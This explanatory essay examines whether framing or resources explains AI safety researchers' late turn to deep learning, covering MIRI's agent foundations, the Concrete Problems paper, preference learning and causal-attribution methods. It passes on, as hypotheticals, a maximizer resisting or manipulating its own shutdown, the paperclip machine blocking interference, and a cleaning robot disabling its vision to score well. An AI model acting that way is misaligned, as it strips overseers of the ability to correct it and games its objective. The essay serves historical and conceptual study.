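# Framing or resources? Testing why AI safety researchers turned late to deep learning

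## The late turn to deep learning and the two explanations for it

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Part of the field concerns machines that do not exist yet and could match or outdo people at most intellectual work. The few people who worked on that part between about 2000 and 2016 mostly did philosophy and mathematics. Deep learning, a way of training large neural networks on data, became the dominant method in AI from 2012, but safety researchers did not begin to experiment on neural networks in significant numbers until about 2016. People dispute the timing of this turn from abstract theory to work on deep learning systems.

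One explanation for AI safety researchers' late turn to deep learning is that they pictured advanced AI as an agent that maximizes a goal, which led them to mathematics. Another is that the field had little money, hardly any machine learning staff and not much computing power. Both explanations are plausible, but they are hard to separate because ideas affect who gives money and money affects whose ideas get worked on.

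### Who worked on AI safety before 2016

The oldest organization is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2012. According to Burden's (2023) history of the field, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, the institute first meant to build a safe advanced AI itself and only later, at an unclear date, turned to studying the dangers. Yudkowsky's early writing was about what goals such an AI should have. In 2001 he sketched a "Friendly AI" that would keep revising its notion of friendliness as it gained experience. In 2004 he proposed that a powerful AI should do what humanity would wish for if people knew more and thought faster. Burden calls the second proposal more a design philosophy than a blueprint, which seems fair.

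Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study threats to humanity's survival, including AI. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) collected most of the period's arguments and brought them to a much wider public. The two institutes had a handful of academics and online writers around them. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal-seeking machine would come to protect itself and gather resources, since both help with almost any goal. Marcus Hutter had defined AIXI, an ideal agent that learns to collect as much reward as possible in any environment a computer could simulate. AIXI would need unlimited computing power to run. Wei Dai developed a new decision theory, and Paul Christiano sketched on a blog how a machine might work out what a person would want on reflection.

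Very little of this work involved running experiments. It was also less eccentric than it can look now. Burden points out that the safety researchers took up decision theory and Bayesian statistics when AI research as a whole was also moving towards modelling an AI system as a rational agent that maximizes expected value. The mainstream of the field later moved on to other methods.

### What deep learning is

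A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up and passes a result on. A "deep" network has many layers. The program learns its weights through training, rather than having people set them by hand. It takes an example, such as a photograph labelled "cat", makes a guess, measures its error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. It often repeats this millions of times. The resulting program works, sometimes very well, but its makers often can't say how.

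Neural networks were decades old by 2012, but according to Burden, hardware had only recently become able to run them at scale. The deep learning era is usually dated from AlexNet, an image classifier that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton presented in 2012. Within a few years, neural networks played most Atari games at a human level and beat a world champion at Go. The computing power used for leading systems doubled roughly every two years until 2010, then every 5.7 months until around 2015.

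By those figures, the best systems were quickly moving out of a small charity's reach. But Krizhevsky and his colleagues had trained AlexNet on two graphics processors, so in 2012 a very small group could afford a modest experiment on a modest network, if it had someone who knew how to run one.

### The utility-maximizer framing

A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better. An agent that maximizes expected utility looks at each action *a* open to it, multiplies the utility of every outcome *o* by the probability of that outcome given the action, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total:

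EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The utility-maximizer framing is the habit of picturing advanced AI as an agent that maximizes a definite goal function. The standard example is Bostrom's paperclip machine, which he described in 2003. Somebody gives a superintelligent system the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The system works out that it could make more by turning the Earth, people included, into a paperclip factory, and that it should stop anyone from interfering, because interference means fewer paperclips. It bears no malice and reaches these conclusions only because it is maximizing its goal.

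Now suppose the paperclip machine has an off switch. Its designers want it to let them switch it off, so they have to decide how much utility it gets when they do. Say, for illustration, that it expects a utility of 100 if it runs undisturbed. If the designers set the utility of being switched off at 50, the machine has a reason to keep people away from the switch. If they set it at 150, the machine has a reason to get itself switched off, perhaps by frightening its owners. Setting it at exactly 100 seems to solve the problem, since the machine then gains nothing by either preventing or causing the shutdown.

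But suppose a gamble pays 200 or 0 with equal chances. If the machine wins, it can keep the 200, and if it loses, it can provoke its owners into switching it off and collect 100. That averages 150, against 100 for steady work. A longer shot, with one chance in ten of 1,000 and otherwise nothing, averages 190 with the same trick. So a machine that is indifferent to its off switch takes wild risks. This trilemma comes from *Corrigibility*, a paper by Nate Soares and others, and Burden retells it in words.

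The trouble follows from the definition of a maximizer and a little arithmetic, and researchers can test a proposed fix the same way, by looking for a case where it fails. Someone who holds the framing therefore has plenty of work to do without a computer. It is less clear that they have any reason to train a network, because a network trained in 2013 had no written-out goal of the kind the argument is about.

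The framing doesn't rule out deep learning, though. Reinforcement learning, the method behind the Atari results, trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and Burden notes that in this sense the maximizer picture fits much of modern machine learning. Someone who believed in utility maximizers in 2013 could have run experiments on small reward-seeking networks to see how they misbehave. Anyone who blames the framing for the delay has to explain why few researchers did.

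### Agent foundations

MIRI's research programme expressed the framing most fully. MIRI announced the programme in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (December 2014). The programme, later called agent foundations, consisted of mathematical research on ideal reasoning and decision-making, which MIRI hoped would help people design powerful AI they could trust. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out six research topics.

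Some of the topics are about reasoning. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, but real reasoners don't. Someone with the complete plans of an elaborate marble machine can still be unsure which chute the marble will come out of, because working it out takes too long. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory of that sort of uncertainty. They also wanted to know how a machine could come to trust a successor smarter than itself, given that it can't check in advance everything the successor would do.

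Another topic is decision-making. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Suppose an agent plays this game against an exact copy of itself. Ordinary causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed and recommends betrayal. But the copy runs the same program and will make the same move, so cooperation would leave both better off. The remaining topics include the off-switch problem and how a machine could learn human values from examples.

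Even the software from this line of work did no learning. In 2014, Mihály Bárász and colleagues, including Christiano and Yudkowsky, wrote programs that play the prisoner's dilemma by reading each other's source code and trying to prove what the opponent will do.

The value learning agenda is an exception. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a machine that is trained on scenes labelled good or bad, with happy people in the good ones, and ends up building smiling dolls. They ask how a system could notice which distinctions its training data left open, so that it could ask its operators about them. It seems a machine learning group could have tried this on an ordinary image classifier in 2014, but Soares and Fallenstein posed it as a theoretical problem.

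### The two explanations as causal claims

The framing explanation is that the turn came late because of how researchers pictured AI and the problem. Someone who pictures a maximizer with an explicit goal will think the hard parts are writing down the right goal and making sure the machine reasons soundly. Both look like mathematics, and how engineers currently build AI looks like a detail.

If the framing explanation is right, different ideas would have changed the timing even with no extra money. If the same few people had pictured advanced AI in 2012 as a trained network whose aims come from its data, they would probably have been running small experiments within a year or two on the same small budgets. If a donor had instead multiplied MIRI's budget in 2012 without changing anyone's ideas, the result would probably have been more theorems.

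Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, and Thomas Woodside made one of the best-known criticisms of the older approach in a 2022 series of posts called *Pragmatic AI Safety*. They described the approach as centred on mathematics and on risks from hypothetical systems. They thought it had made little progress because deep learning resists the precise mathematical treatment that its researchers preferred. As a warning, they cited computer vision, where very able people in the 1980s treated seeing as a problem in applied mathematics, but methods that relied on data and computing power later proved more successful. Their criticism leaves open how much of the delay the older approach caused, but anyone who accepts it accepts most of what the framing explanation needs.

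According to the resource explanation, the turn came late because researchers lacked money, trained staff, computing power or access to models. If so, believers in utility maximizers who had a few machine learning engineers and some graphics processors in 2012 should have begun experiments years earlier without changing their ideas, if only to show a small network gaming its reward. A change in ideas without more resources should have led to more essays about neural networks but hardly any experiments.

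Burden's history is close to this view in places. After *Superintelligence* and the early successes of deep learning, talent and funding arrived and new institutions followed, so the field could take on empirical work as well as theory. But according to the same chapter, deep learning also spurred the experiments by showing people what advanced AI might look like, which is an explanation based on ideas. The chapter therefore supports both explanations and doesn't weigh them against each other.

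The resource explanation also combines shortages that should be treated separately. Computing power is the weakest candidate for the first years, given the modest hardware AlexNet ran on. A shortage of staff is a much stronger one. In July 2015 MIRI (2015) had three people on its research team, chosen for their mathematics and computer science, and wrote that this limited the number of problems it could tackle. But it also claimed that its approach could grow dramatically because it had already produced a very large number of open problems. This weakens the support for the resource explanation, since extra researchers were meant to do more of the same work. The post was also a fundraising appeal, which gave MIRI good reason to sound sure of its plan, so it is decent evidence of what MIRI intended but weak evidence of what three different hires would have done.

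### Other candidate causes

Ideas about maximizers and shortage of resources are not the only suspects. At least four others could have delayed the turn:

- Doubt about deep learning was reasonable for a long time, since in the late 2000s the best that neural networks had to show was success at narrow tasks such as reading handwritten digits, and hardly anyone expected them to lead to general AI soon.
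- Some feared speeding AI up, and Soares and Fallenstein deliberately restricted their agenda to tools that would help with making AI safe in particular, as opposed to making it more intelligent in general.
- Theory looked like the neglected task, so a small group could expect to add more there than in a crowded field, and Soares and Fallenstein left out program verification, which they considered essential, because plenty of people were already working on it.
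- Machine learning researchers tended to dismiss the subject, and Hendrycks explained that he and his co-authors had left a full discussion of existential risk out of an academic paper because much of the audience would not have been receptive.

In a comment included in the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks said he would try to win over machine learning researchers with interesting problems and prestige, because he thought arguments from alignment philosophy would not bring in enough of them in time.

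Doubt about deep learning is the cause most easily confused with the framing explanation, because both concern how researchers thought. The doubt is a forecast about which technology will work, while the framing is a picture of what a finished AI will be like. A surprising result, in Go for example, can change a person's forecast overnight without changing that picture.

### A late turn may still have been a good bet

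The turn's lateness is a matter of dates, and whether it was a mistake is a separate question, which MIRI had an answer to at the time. MIRI chose its problems by asking what it would still be unable to solve even if the challenge were far simpler. One example was writing a program that would fill the universe with as much diamond as possible, given a computer the size of Jupiter. Nobody knew how to write it. Brute force can find a strategy that raises a score, but this program would also have to identify carbon atoms in its own model of the world, and keep doing so after it discovered that atoms are made of smaller things.

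MIRI distinguished two sorts of open problem. It saw deep learning as "a very powerful and exciting tool" for problems that people already knew how to solve in principle, with unlimited computing power, and needed to solve in practice. The institute wanted to work on problems that nobody could solve even in principle, and expected the answers to be useful whatever kind of AI was developed. So in 2015 it knew about deep learning and turned it down for a stated reason. That reason also suits a poor organization very well, because researchers can study a question that assumes unlimited computing power without buying any. The argument alone doesn't show whether MIRI's lack of money shaped the question.

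Two further arguments supported the choice. The first was that testing is not enough. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, and it produced a circuit that worked as a radio, picking up and amplifying signals from nearby computers. A designer who tested only in simulation would have missed this, and a smarter system could find stranger shortcuts. The second was an analogy with chess. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no machine could play it. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a program could play perfectly by searching the tree of possible moves. That search was far too slow to run, but practical programs grew out of the idea over the following decades. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do for general intelligence what Shannon had done for chess, and they acknowledged that work begun so early might turn out to be irrelevant.

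The chess comparison is good support for theory in general but weaker support for this theory, because Shannon already knew the rules of chess. Burden is pessimistic about the bet because rigorous frameworks take time and will probably not arrive soon enough if deep learning simply scales up to superintelligence. Burden made this judgement in 2023, with information that nobody had in 2014.

MIRI eventually took up software and experiments, but Soares (2018), in *2018 update our new research directions*, described the newer work as attacking the same sort of problem from new angles. Researchers can evidently start running experiments and keep their old picture of AI, so counting experiments is not enough to establish that anyone had changed their mind.

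## When the turn happened, and what it was late compared with

How late the turn came depends on when deep learning should have caught safety researchers' attention and when they took it up. Plausible choices for these two dates make the turn as much as eight years late, or even early.

### Where to start counting

The usual starting point is AlexNet in 2012, but that is early for someone worried about machines that outwit people, because AlexNet labeled photographs and didn't plan or pursue goals.

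A year later Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind, an AI company in London, published early results on Atari games. Their network did learn to collect reward, so 2013 seems a fairer starting date for researchers who worried about reward-seeking agents. Others would choose March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. The latest plausible starting date is 2020, when the company OpenAI introduced GPT-3. This large language model was trained to predict text, but it could do many tasks it hadn't been specifically trained for.

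The choice of start date affects the comparison between the two explanations. Counting from 2012 assumes that a sensible person would have seen an image classifier as relevant to advanced AI, and much of the framing explanation is that early researchers failed to see this. Counting from 2016 or 2020 instead treats several years of doubt about deep learning as reasonable, which leaves less delay to explain.

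### Two papers that mark the end

The first common marker of the turn is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which described five ways machine learning systems can cause accidents and proposed experiments on each. Its running example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker, or disable its own vision so that it finds no mess. It can't ask people about every object it might throw away. It might try a wet mop on an electrical outlet, and habits learned in an office could be dangerous on a factory floor. For this last problem, the paper suggested training a speech recognizer on a standard dataset, then checking whether it accurately estimates how unreliable it is on noisy or accented speech, a test that a machine learning group could start at once.

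The paper marks the turn because its authors meant it as a break with earlier discussion of AI safety. They worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and wrote that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had so far paid little attention to modern machine learning. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's announcement of the paper, called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". Other researchers took up the paper's list of problems, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) calls it a commonly cited taxonomy, on the basis of a survey of 170 papers.

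However, the break was less complete than the announcement suggests. Two of the five problems, the vase and the disabled vision, come from giving a system the wrong objective function, as does the problem with the paperclip machine. The kind of system was new, and so was the plan to run experiments, though the paper itself reports no new ones.

The second marker does. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, first posted on 12 June 2017, trained neural networks on goals that nobody had written down. A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. One network learns to predict these choices by giving every moment of behaviour a reward. A second network learns to act so as to collect as much of the predicted reward as it can. If the first network's rewards add up to *R*₁ over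 the first clip and *R*₂ over the second, the method assumes that the person prefers the first clip with probability

P = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

With totals of 2 and 1, this comes to about 73%. If the person picks the second clip after all, training lowers the first clip's predicted reward and raises the second's.

On simulated robot tasks, the system came close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward after 700 such comparisons. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, and with human feedback the system never got past the first level of Qbert. It also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which no reward function existed, using 900 comparisons collected in under an hour.

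Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that earlier researchers had trained systems on human ratings and rankings. Their contribution was to make the approach work with deep networks. They did so partly for long-term safety reasons, citing Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on the older worry about a gap between human values and the objectives of AI systems. If the turn means doing experiments on neural networks, their paper is a better marker of it than the 2016 paper.

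### The argument for prosaic alignment

Paul Christiano, a co-author of both papers, also wrote the best-known justification for the turn. In a 2016 blog post, he asked what would happen if people built "prosaic" advanced AI, which would match human abilities using known methods, without revealing anything fundamentally new about intelligence.

He thought this was at least conceivable, and that nobody would know how to align such a system, or make it do what its operators want. Waiting wouldn't necessarily help, because if the builders discovered nothing new about intelligence along the way, they might also learn nothing that made alignment easier. So this case was a natural priority for researchers to study in advance.

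The argument only requires deep learning to be a likely enough route to advanced AI to prepare for, not the likeliest one, so a small field could accept it and still reasonably put most of its people elsewhere. The more serious disagreement was about whether such systems could be made safe at all. Several MIRI researchers doubted that anyone could align a messy system that training had happened to find, and preferred to work towards AI built on principles they understood, along the lines of probability theory. Someone who shares that doubt can accept every step of the argument about prosaic AI and still conclude that people should build something else.

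Christiano needed no graphics processors to make this argument, so a shortage of equipment can't explain why it came as late as 2016. But the argument was much less persuasive before the Atari and Go results, so its date doesn't show that the utility-maximizer framing had held it back.

### The delay for each pair of dates

A third possible end date is the first year in which most AI safety papers used neural networks. It is the most demanding of the three, since two papers are too few to show that the field had turned. Nobody seems to have counted this, so the last column below assumes 2020 to show how much the answer could change. Delays are in calendar years.

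| Start date | *Concrete Problems* (2016) | *Human preferences* (2017) | Most safety papers (2020, assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Atari (2013) | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| AlphaGo (2016) | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | −4 | −3 | 0 |

A negative number means safety researchers moved first. If the case for deep learning only became strong with GPT-3, then Amodei, Christiano and their colleagues were early, even if most of the field was not.

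The zero in the AlphaGo row may be misleading. Amodei and colleagues published about three months after the match with Lee, which is a short time to write a long paper with six authors and a large bibliography. They cite Go as an example of recent progress, but they had probably started thinking about these problems before the match. Two of them had already written informally about AI safety.

### What the publication counts can show

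Two groups have built collections of papers that could be counted to help settle the third end date, but both collections have problems.

Riedel and Deibel (2020), in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, collected research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. They included a work only if concern about transformative AI had directly motivated it, and left it out if its authors would probably have written it anyway. They aimed for near-complete coverage only of the conventional papers, about 360 in all, that 17 safety-focused organizations produced from 2016 to 2020.

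Their counts for technical safety don't even agree on the direction of travel:

| Technical safety papers | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| From safety organizations | 73 | 50 |
| From all organizations | 92 | 82 |
| Including blog posts and other web content | 125 | 161 |

Riedel and Deibel couldn't explain the fall and warned against drawing strong conclusions from any of their data. One problem is that they dated preprints by first appearance, but changed the date to the year of journal publication if a journal later published them. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a decision theory paper by Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares, therefore counts as a 2020 paper, though it had been available since at least 2017.

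A bigger difficulty for dating the turn is that the database's thorough coverage begins in 2016, the year of the first marker, so there is no reliable earlier period to compare with. Riedel and Deibel also sorted works only into technical safety and broader questions such as policy. A theorem about decision theory and an experiment on a neural network both count as technical, so the database can't show when the second kind of work overtook the first.

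For *Researching Alignment Research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) gathered papers from the preprint server arXiv and posts from the Alignment Forum, where safety researchers publish and discuss their work. They found that the number of papers and posts grew rapidly between 2012 and 2022. That would fit a turn partway through the decade, but the total doesn't show which methods researchers used, and theory could have grown just as fast as experiments. Forum posts are also a poor measure of growth, because a rise may partly reflect people bringing ideas to the forum that they used to discuss elsewhere.

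Kirchner and colleagues explain in their summary, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research* (2022), that they started from Riedel and Deibel's list and added papers cautiously. Agreement between the two collections would therefore prove little. Their preprint count also fell in the most recent years. They suspected that they had missed papers, so they trained a program to distinguish alignment papers from the other papers that those papers cite, and ran it over the AI section of the preprint server. When they included the papers it found, the count rose rapidly instead. It's quite possible that Riedel and Deibel's drop in 2020 was also partly due to missed papers.

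Kirchner and colleagues also used a program to group the texts by similarity. It found five clusters, which they labelled after skimming the articles: foundations, which includes much of the older theoretical work; agents, usually trained by reinforcement learning; systems such as language models that turn an input into an output; governance; and human values. The foundations cluster was largely disconnected from the applied ones, and a relatively small number of people wrote much of it. This suggests that the turn may have happened less because theorists changed their minds than because a second community grew alongside them, though grouping texts by topic can't show who changed their mind.

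Newer surveys don't fill the gap. A 2025 review of technical AI safety sorts work from November 2024 to November 2025 by research agenda, according to its *Methodology* page. This helps show what the field does now, but it doesn't provide a yearly count.

### Which work counts as deep learning

Even a perfect collection would need a rule for what counts as part of the turn. Reinforcement learning is the first hard case. Christiano's system used deep neural networks throughout, so it was deep learning by the ordinary definition. But many people use the term more narrowly, for networks that learn from fixed data rather than trial and error. Hendrycks and Woodside complained in 2022 that the safety community had until fairly recently spent a very large share of its resources on reinforcement learning, which left few people for deep learning in this narrower sense. By their usage, the turn came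 some years after 2017.

Reinforcement learning fits the picture of AI as a utility maximizer, so we would expect researchers who kept that picture to begin there. If they did, the framing influenced what they studied after the turn as well as when they turned. But after AlphaGo, many machine learning researchers also expected progress in reinforcement learning, so the choice is weak evidence about anyone's picture of AI.

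The other hard case is writing about neural networks without training any. If it counts, *Concrete Problems* and Christiano's argument about prosaic AI qualify, and some informal writing from 2015 probably does too. If only experiments count, the turn begins with work like the 2017 paper. The wider rule favours an earlier date. It is also a better test of the framing explanation, because a shortage of resources would hold back experiments much more than essays.

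The date of the turn also depends on whether motive decides what counts as safety research. In 2013, researchers showed that changes to an image too small for a person to see could make a deep network misclassify it. These altered images, called adversarial examples, are plainly a safety problem for neural networks, but Riedel and Deibel generally exclude work on them because most of it has nothing to do with transformative AI. If it counted, the delay after AlexNet would be one year. The exclusion makes sense for a history of people worried about advanced AI, but it makes the turn look later because it removes experiments on networks and leaves theory in place. MIRI's decision to stop publishing most of its research by default makes the turn look earlier, because the theory it kept private is missing from the later counts.

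### How fast everyone else moved

Every field takes time to adopt a new method, so only the part of the safety field's four- or five-year delay that exceeds the normal lag needs a special explanation. That excess is the safety field's delay minus that of a comparable group.

Computer vision switched quickly, with most entrants in AlexNet's contest using deep networks within about two years. Language processing switched more slowly, mostly between 2014 and 2017. These dates are rough, and a proper baseline would need the yearly share of papers in each field that used neural networks. Vision is also a harsh comparison, because AlexNet had beaten vision researchers at the task they were working on, while no neural network had beaten MIRI at decision theory.

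Research on learning goals from people is a closer match. Christiano and colleagues list work on reinforcement learning from human ratings, rankings or preferences from 2011 onwards. They describe the move to large deep networks as a recent trend, and their examples date from 2016 and 2017. The people on this list were mostly ordinary machine learning researchers, with no special attachment to paperclip machines, and they seem to have turned at about the same time as the safety field. Counting from AlexNet, their lag was about four years. The excess delay depends on the marker and on which group sets the baseline:

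| Safety marker | Delay after AlexNet | Excess over vision (2 years) | Excess over learning from people (4 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems* (2016) | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| *Human preferences* (2017) | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The second baseline is limited evidence because it comes from a short list of related work in a single paper, and that list was written to show where the paper fits in. Still, it suggests that one kind of safety research may have had little excess delay.

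The tools used in the 2017 experiment support the same conclusion. The seven Atari games were the ones Mnih had used in 2013, and the robot simulator dated from 2012, but the two training algorithms and the software dated from 2015 and 2016. A safety group with a good engineer could have tried something cruder on the Atari games in 2013 or 2014, but it could hardly have run this experiment much before 2016.

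Amodei and colleagues also mention researchers who work on the safety of machines that act in the physical world, which is another useful comparison. These researchers had mathematically verified the entire federal system for avoiding aircraft collisions, but by 2016 they hadn't done much with modern machine learning either, because such proofs are often not feasible for learned systems. They had a working method, real machines to apply it to and no need for a theory of superintelligence. If they were also slow, relying on proofs may delay a group's turn to deep learning regardless of how it pictures AI. That would explain part of MIRI's lateness without the utility-maximizer framing, though the framing may be one reason MIRI chose to work by proof.

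## Why the delay does not divide neatly into two shares

MIRI may have worked by proof because of how it pictured AI, because it had hired mathematicians, or because each reinforced the other. So even if everyone agreed that the turn came four years late, it would be hard to say how many of those years were due to framing and how many to resources. More evidence would help, but the effect of some pairs of causes can't be divided between them.

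### How the causes connect

In a causal diagram, an arrow from one factor to another means that changing the first would change the second. A diagram for a safety group in the early 2010s needs only four factors: the founders' backgrounds, the group's framing, its resources, and whether it ran experiments on neural networks.

| Arrow | How it could work |
|---|---|
| Backgrounds → framing | Philosophers and mathematicians tend to see a problem for philosophy and mathematics |
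| Backgrounds → resources | Founders know some donors and possible recruits but not others |
| Framing → experiments | A group's picture of AI affects which projects look worth doing |
| Framing → resources | Ideas attract some donors and staff, and affect whom a group wants to hire |
| Resources → framing | New staff bring their own picture of AI, and donors have opinions too |
| Resources → experiments | Somebody has to write the code and pay for the processors |

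Framing affects experiments both directly and through resources. Suppose a donor who worries about the paperclip machine gives money to a group that writes about it, and the group hires a logician. The group then has no engineer, which looks like a shortage of resources, but its ideas caused the shortage. Resources are a mediator here, meaning a factor through which a cause works. Framing can also be a mediator, for example when a donor pays for an engineer whose daily experience with neural networks changes how everyone else in the group pictures AI.

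Founders' backgrounds are a confounder, a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome and can make the two move together without one causing the other. Someone who left a machine learning laboratory in 2012 to found a safety group would probably have pictured advanced AI as a trained network, and would also have known engineers to hire. The group would have run experiments early, and an outsider might have credited its ideas even if the only reason was that it had the engineers.

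The diagram can't show interaction, where the effect of one cause depends on whether another is present. A group that wants to run experiments but has nobody who can is not much better off than a group that has an engineer but no experiments for them to run. The arrows show which factors matter, but working out how they combine takes numbers.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Nobody has measured these effects, so the figures below are invented to show the arithmetic. Each is the yearly chance that a small safety group in 2013 runs a deep learning safety experiment. "Different framing" means the group's researchers picture advanced AI as a trained network whose aims come from its data. "More resources" means the group has a couple of machine learning engineers and some graphics processors.

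| | Resources as they were | More resources |
|---|---|---|
| Framing as it was | 5% | 10% |
| Different framing | 15% | 50% |

Changing both the framing and the resources raises the chance from 5% to 50%, or 45 percentage points. If the framing changes first, the chance goes from 5% to 15%. Framing then accounts for 10 points, or 22% of the rise, and resources account for the other 78%. If the resources change first, the chance goes from 5% to 10%, and the new framing then raises it to 50%. Framing now accounts for 40 points, or 89% of the rise. Both calculations use the same group and the same four chances, and differ only in which change is counted first.

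This happens because the separate effects, 10 points and 5 points, add up to only 15 of the 45 points. The other 30 appear only when both changes are present. Epidemiologists have a standard formula for this extra part, which *Relationship between mediation analysis and the structured life course approach* gives as *Y*₁₁ − *Y*₁₀ − *Y*₀₁ + *Y*₀₀. Here *Y*₁₁ is the outcome with both causes present, *Y*₀₀ is the outcome with neither, and *Y*₁₀ and *Y*₀₁ are the outcomes with one cause each. In the example that is 50 − 15 − 10 + 5 = 30.

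If we work backwards from 50%, removing the new framing lowers the figure by 40 points, or 89% of the rise, and removing the resources lowers it by 35 points, or 78%. These shares add up to 167%. *Explanation in causal inference* (2016), by the Harvard epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, discusses a similar case in medicine, in which genetic variants are associated with both smoking and lung cancer. If nobody smoked, almost all of the variants' effect on lung cancer would disappear. It is therefore correct to attribute the extra cancers to the variants, and also to attribute almost all of them to smoking.

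One way to get a single answer is to average each cause's contribution over the two orders. Framing then contributes (10 + 40) / 2 = 25 points and resources contribute (5 + 35) / 2 = 20 points, a split of 56% to 44%. This average is called the Shapley value, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 for dividing what a group of players earns together. The method treats the causes alike, and the shares always add up to the total.

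But the averaged split is a convention, which here cuts the 30 shared points in half and gives 15 to each cause. Dividing them in proportion to the separate effects would give framing 67% and resources 33%. Leaving them undivided would give framing 22%, resources 11% and the combination 67%. People can prefer different splits and still agree about what would have happened to the group. Courts sometimes have to pick a rule because they must apportion responsibility for a harm, but a historian of AI safety doesn't. Strassfeld's law review article *Causal Comparisons* examines the several meanings of the claim that one cause was more important than another.

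The shares also depend on whether the effect is measured in percentage points or in years of waiting. If the yearly chance of a first experiment stays constant, the average wait is one divided by that chance. The wait is 20 years as things stood, 10 years with more resources, about 6.7 years with a different framing, and 2 years with both. Changing the framing first saves 13.3 of the 18 years, or 74%, while changing it last saves 8 years, or 44%. Framing's share is therefore larger when it changes first, the reverse of the result in percentage points. The average over the two orders, 59% for framing and 41% for resources, differs much less from its percentage-point equivalent, but that is partly coincidence.

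The framing alone triples the chance, from 5% to 15%, and the resources alone double it to 10%. If both together gave 30%, there would be no interaction in ratios, because three times two is six, but the chance would still be 10 points higher than the 20% that adding the two increases would give. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide for medical researchers, treats the choice between ratios and differences as a basic problem in reporting interactions. A claim that two causes of the delay reinforced each other is therefore unclear unless it specifies differences in chance, ratios of chances or years of delay.

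### When causes do have shares

The classic statement of the problem comes from a debate about genes and IQ. In 1969 the psychologist Arthur Jensen claimed that differences in IQ were mostly genetic and that better schools would do little about them. The geneticist Richard Lewontin replied to this kind of reasoning in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974) with the example of two men building a wall. If both men lay bricks, we can divide the credit fairly by counting the bricks each has laid. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be an absurd way to divide it.

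Elliott Sober opens his 1988 essay *Apportioning causal responsibility* with an example of causes that do have shares. He asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. The question has an answer because each force has its own law and the two forces add. If gravity alone would give the particle an acceleration of 1 and electricity alone would give it 3 in the same direction, together they give it 4. Electricity's share is three quarters whichever force we count first.

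The delay can be divided into shares only if each cause has the same effect whether or not the other is present. The invented group would have met this condition if both changes together had raised its chance to 20%. Framing would then have added 10 points and resources 5 in either order, so framing would account for two thirds of the increase and resources for one third. Essays about neural networks may come close to meeting the condition, since a change in framing would probably have affected them about as much in a poor group as in a rich one. Experiments are further from meeting it, because each change would have had little effect on them without the other.

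Lewontin argues that adding effects together gives a reasonable approximation only for cases close to the average. That may be good enough for a slightly bigger budget or a slight change of opinion. But the turn to deep learning involved large changes in both money and ideas, where the approximation is least reliable.

Lewontin also criticized measuring a cause's importance by how much of the variation between cases it explains, as the statistical technique of analysis of variance does. Suppose there were ten safety groups in 2013, all with the old framing, and five had more resources. By the invented numbers, the five richer groups would each have a 10% chance of an experiment each year and the others 5%. Resources would explain all of that difference and framing none of it, because every group had the same framing. Yet changing the framing would have raised the richer groups' chance by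 40 points. It would also have widened the gap between richer and poorer groups from 5 points to 35, so removing one cause of the delay can increase the effect of the other.

Lewontin instead wanted the full table of outcomes for every combination of causes, which geneticists call the norm of reaction. The four-cell table above is a small one. The abstract of philosopher Robert Northcott's *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) describes a common compromise, in which it makes no sense to give either genes or environment particular credit for one individual's trait, but one of them may still explain more of the variation across a population. MIRI is a single case, like the individual. A claim that resources explained 60% of the delay could at best describe a set of groups, and it might be false of a different set.

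Comparing the two causes also requires deciding how big a change in each to compare. Peter Taylor, in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited* (2006), complains that Lewontin's examples blur the line between effects and the measurable factors that produce them. The worked example has the same weakness. Money can be measured in dollars and staff by headcount, but framing has no unit. A historian who compares a tenfold budget increase with a mild change of emphasis will find that resources mattered more. Comparing one extra engineer with a complete change of mind will probably give the opposite result.

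### Effects that pass through money

So far the example has varied framing and resources separately, but the diagram connects them. To include the connection, suppose that 20% of groups with the old framing get the extra resources, compared with 60% of groups with the different framing, perhaps because donors and engineers find its ideas more attractive. These figures are also invented.

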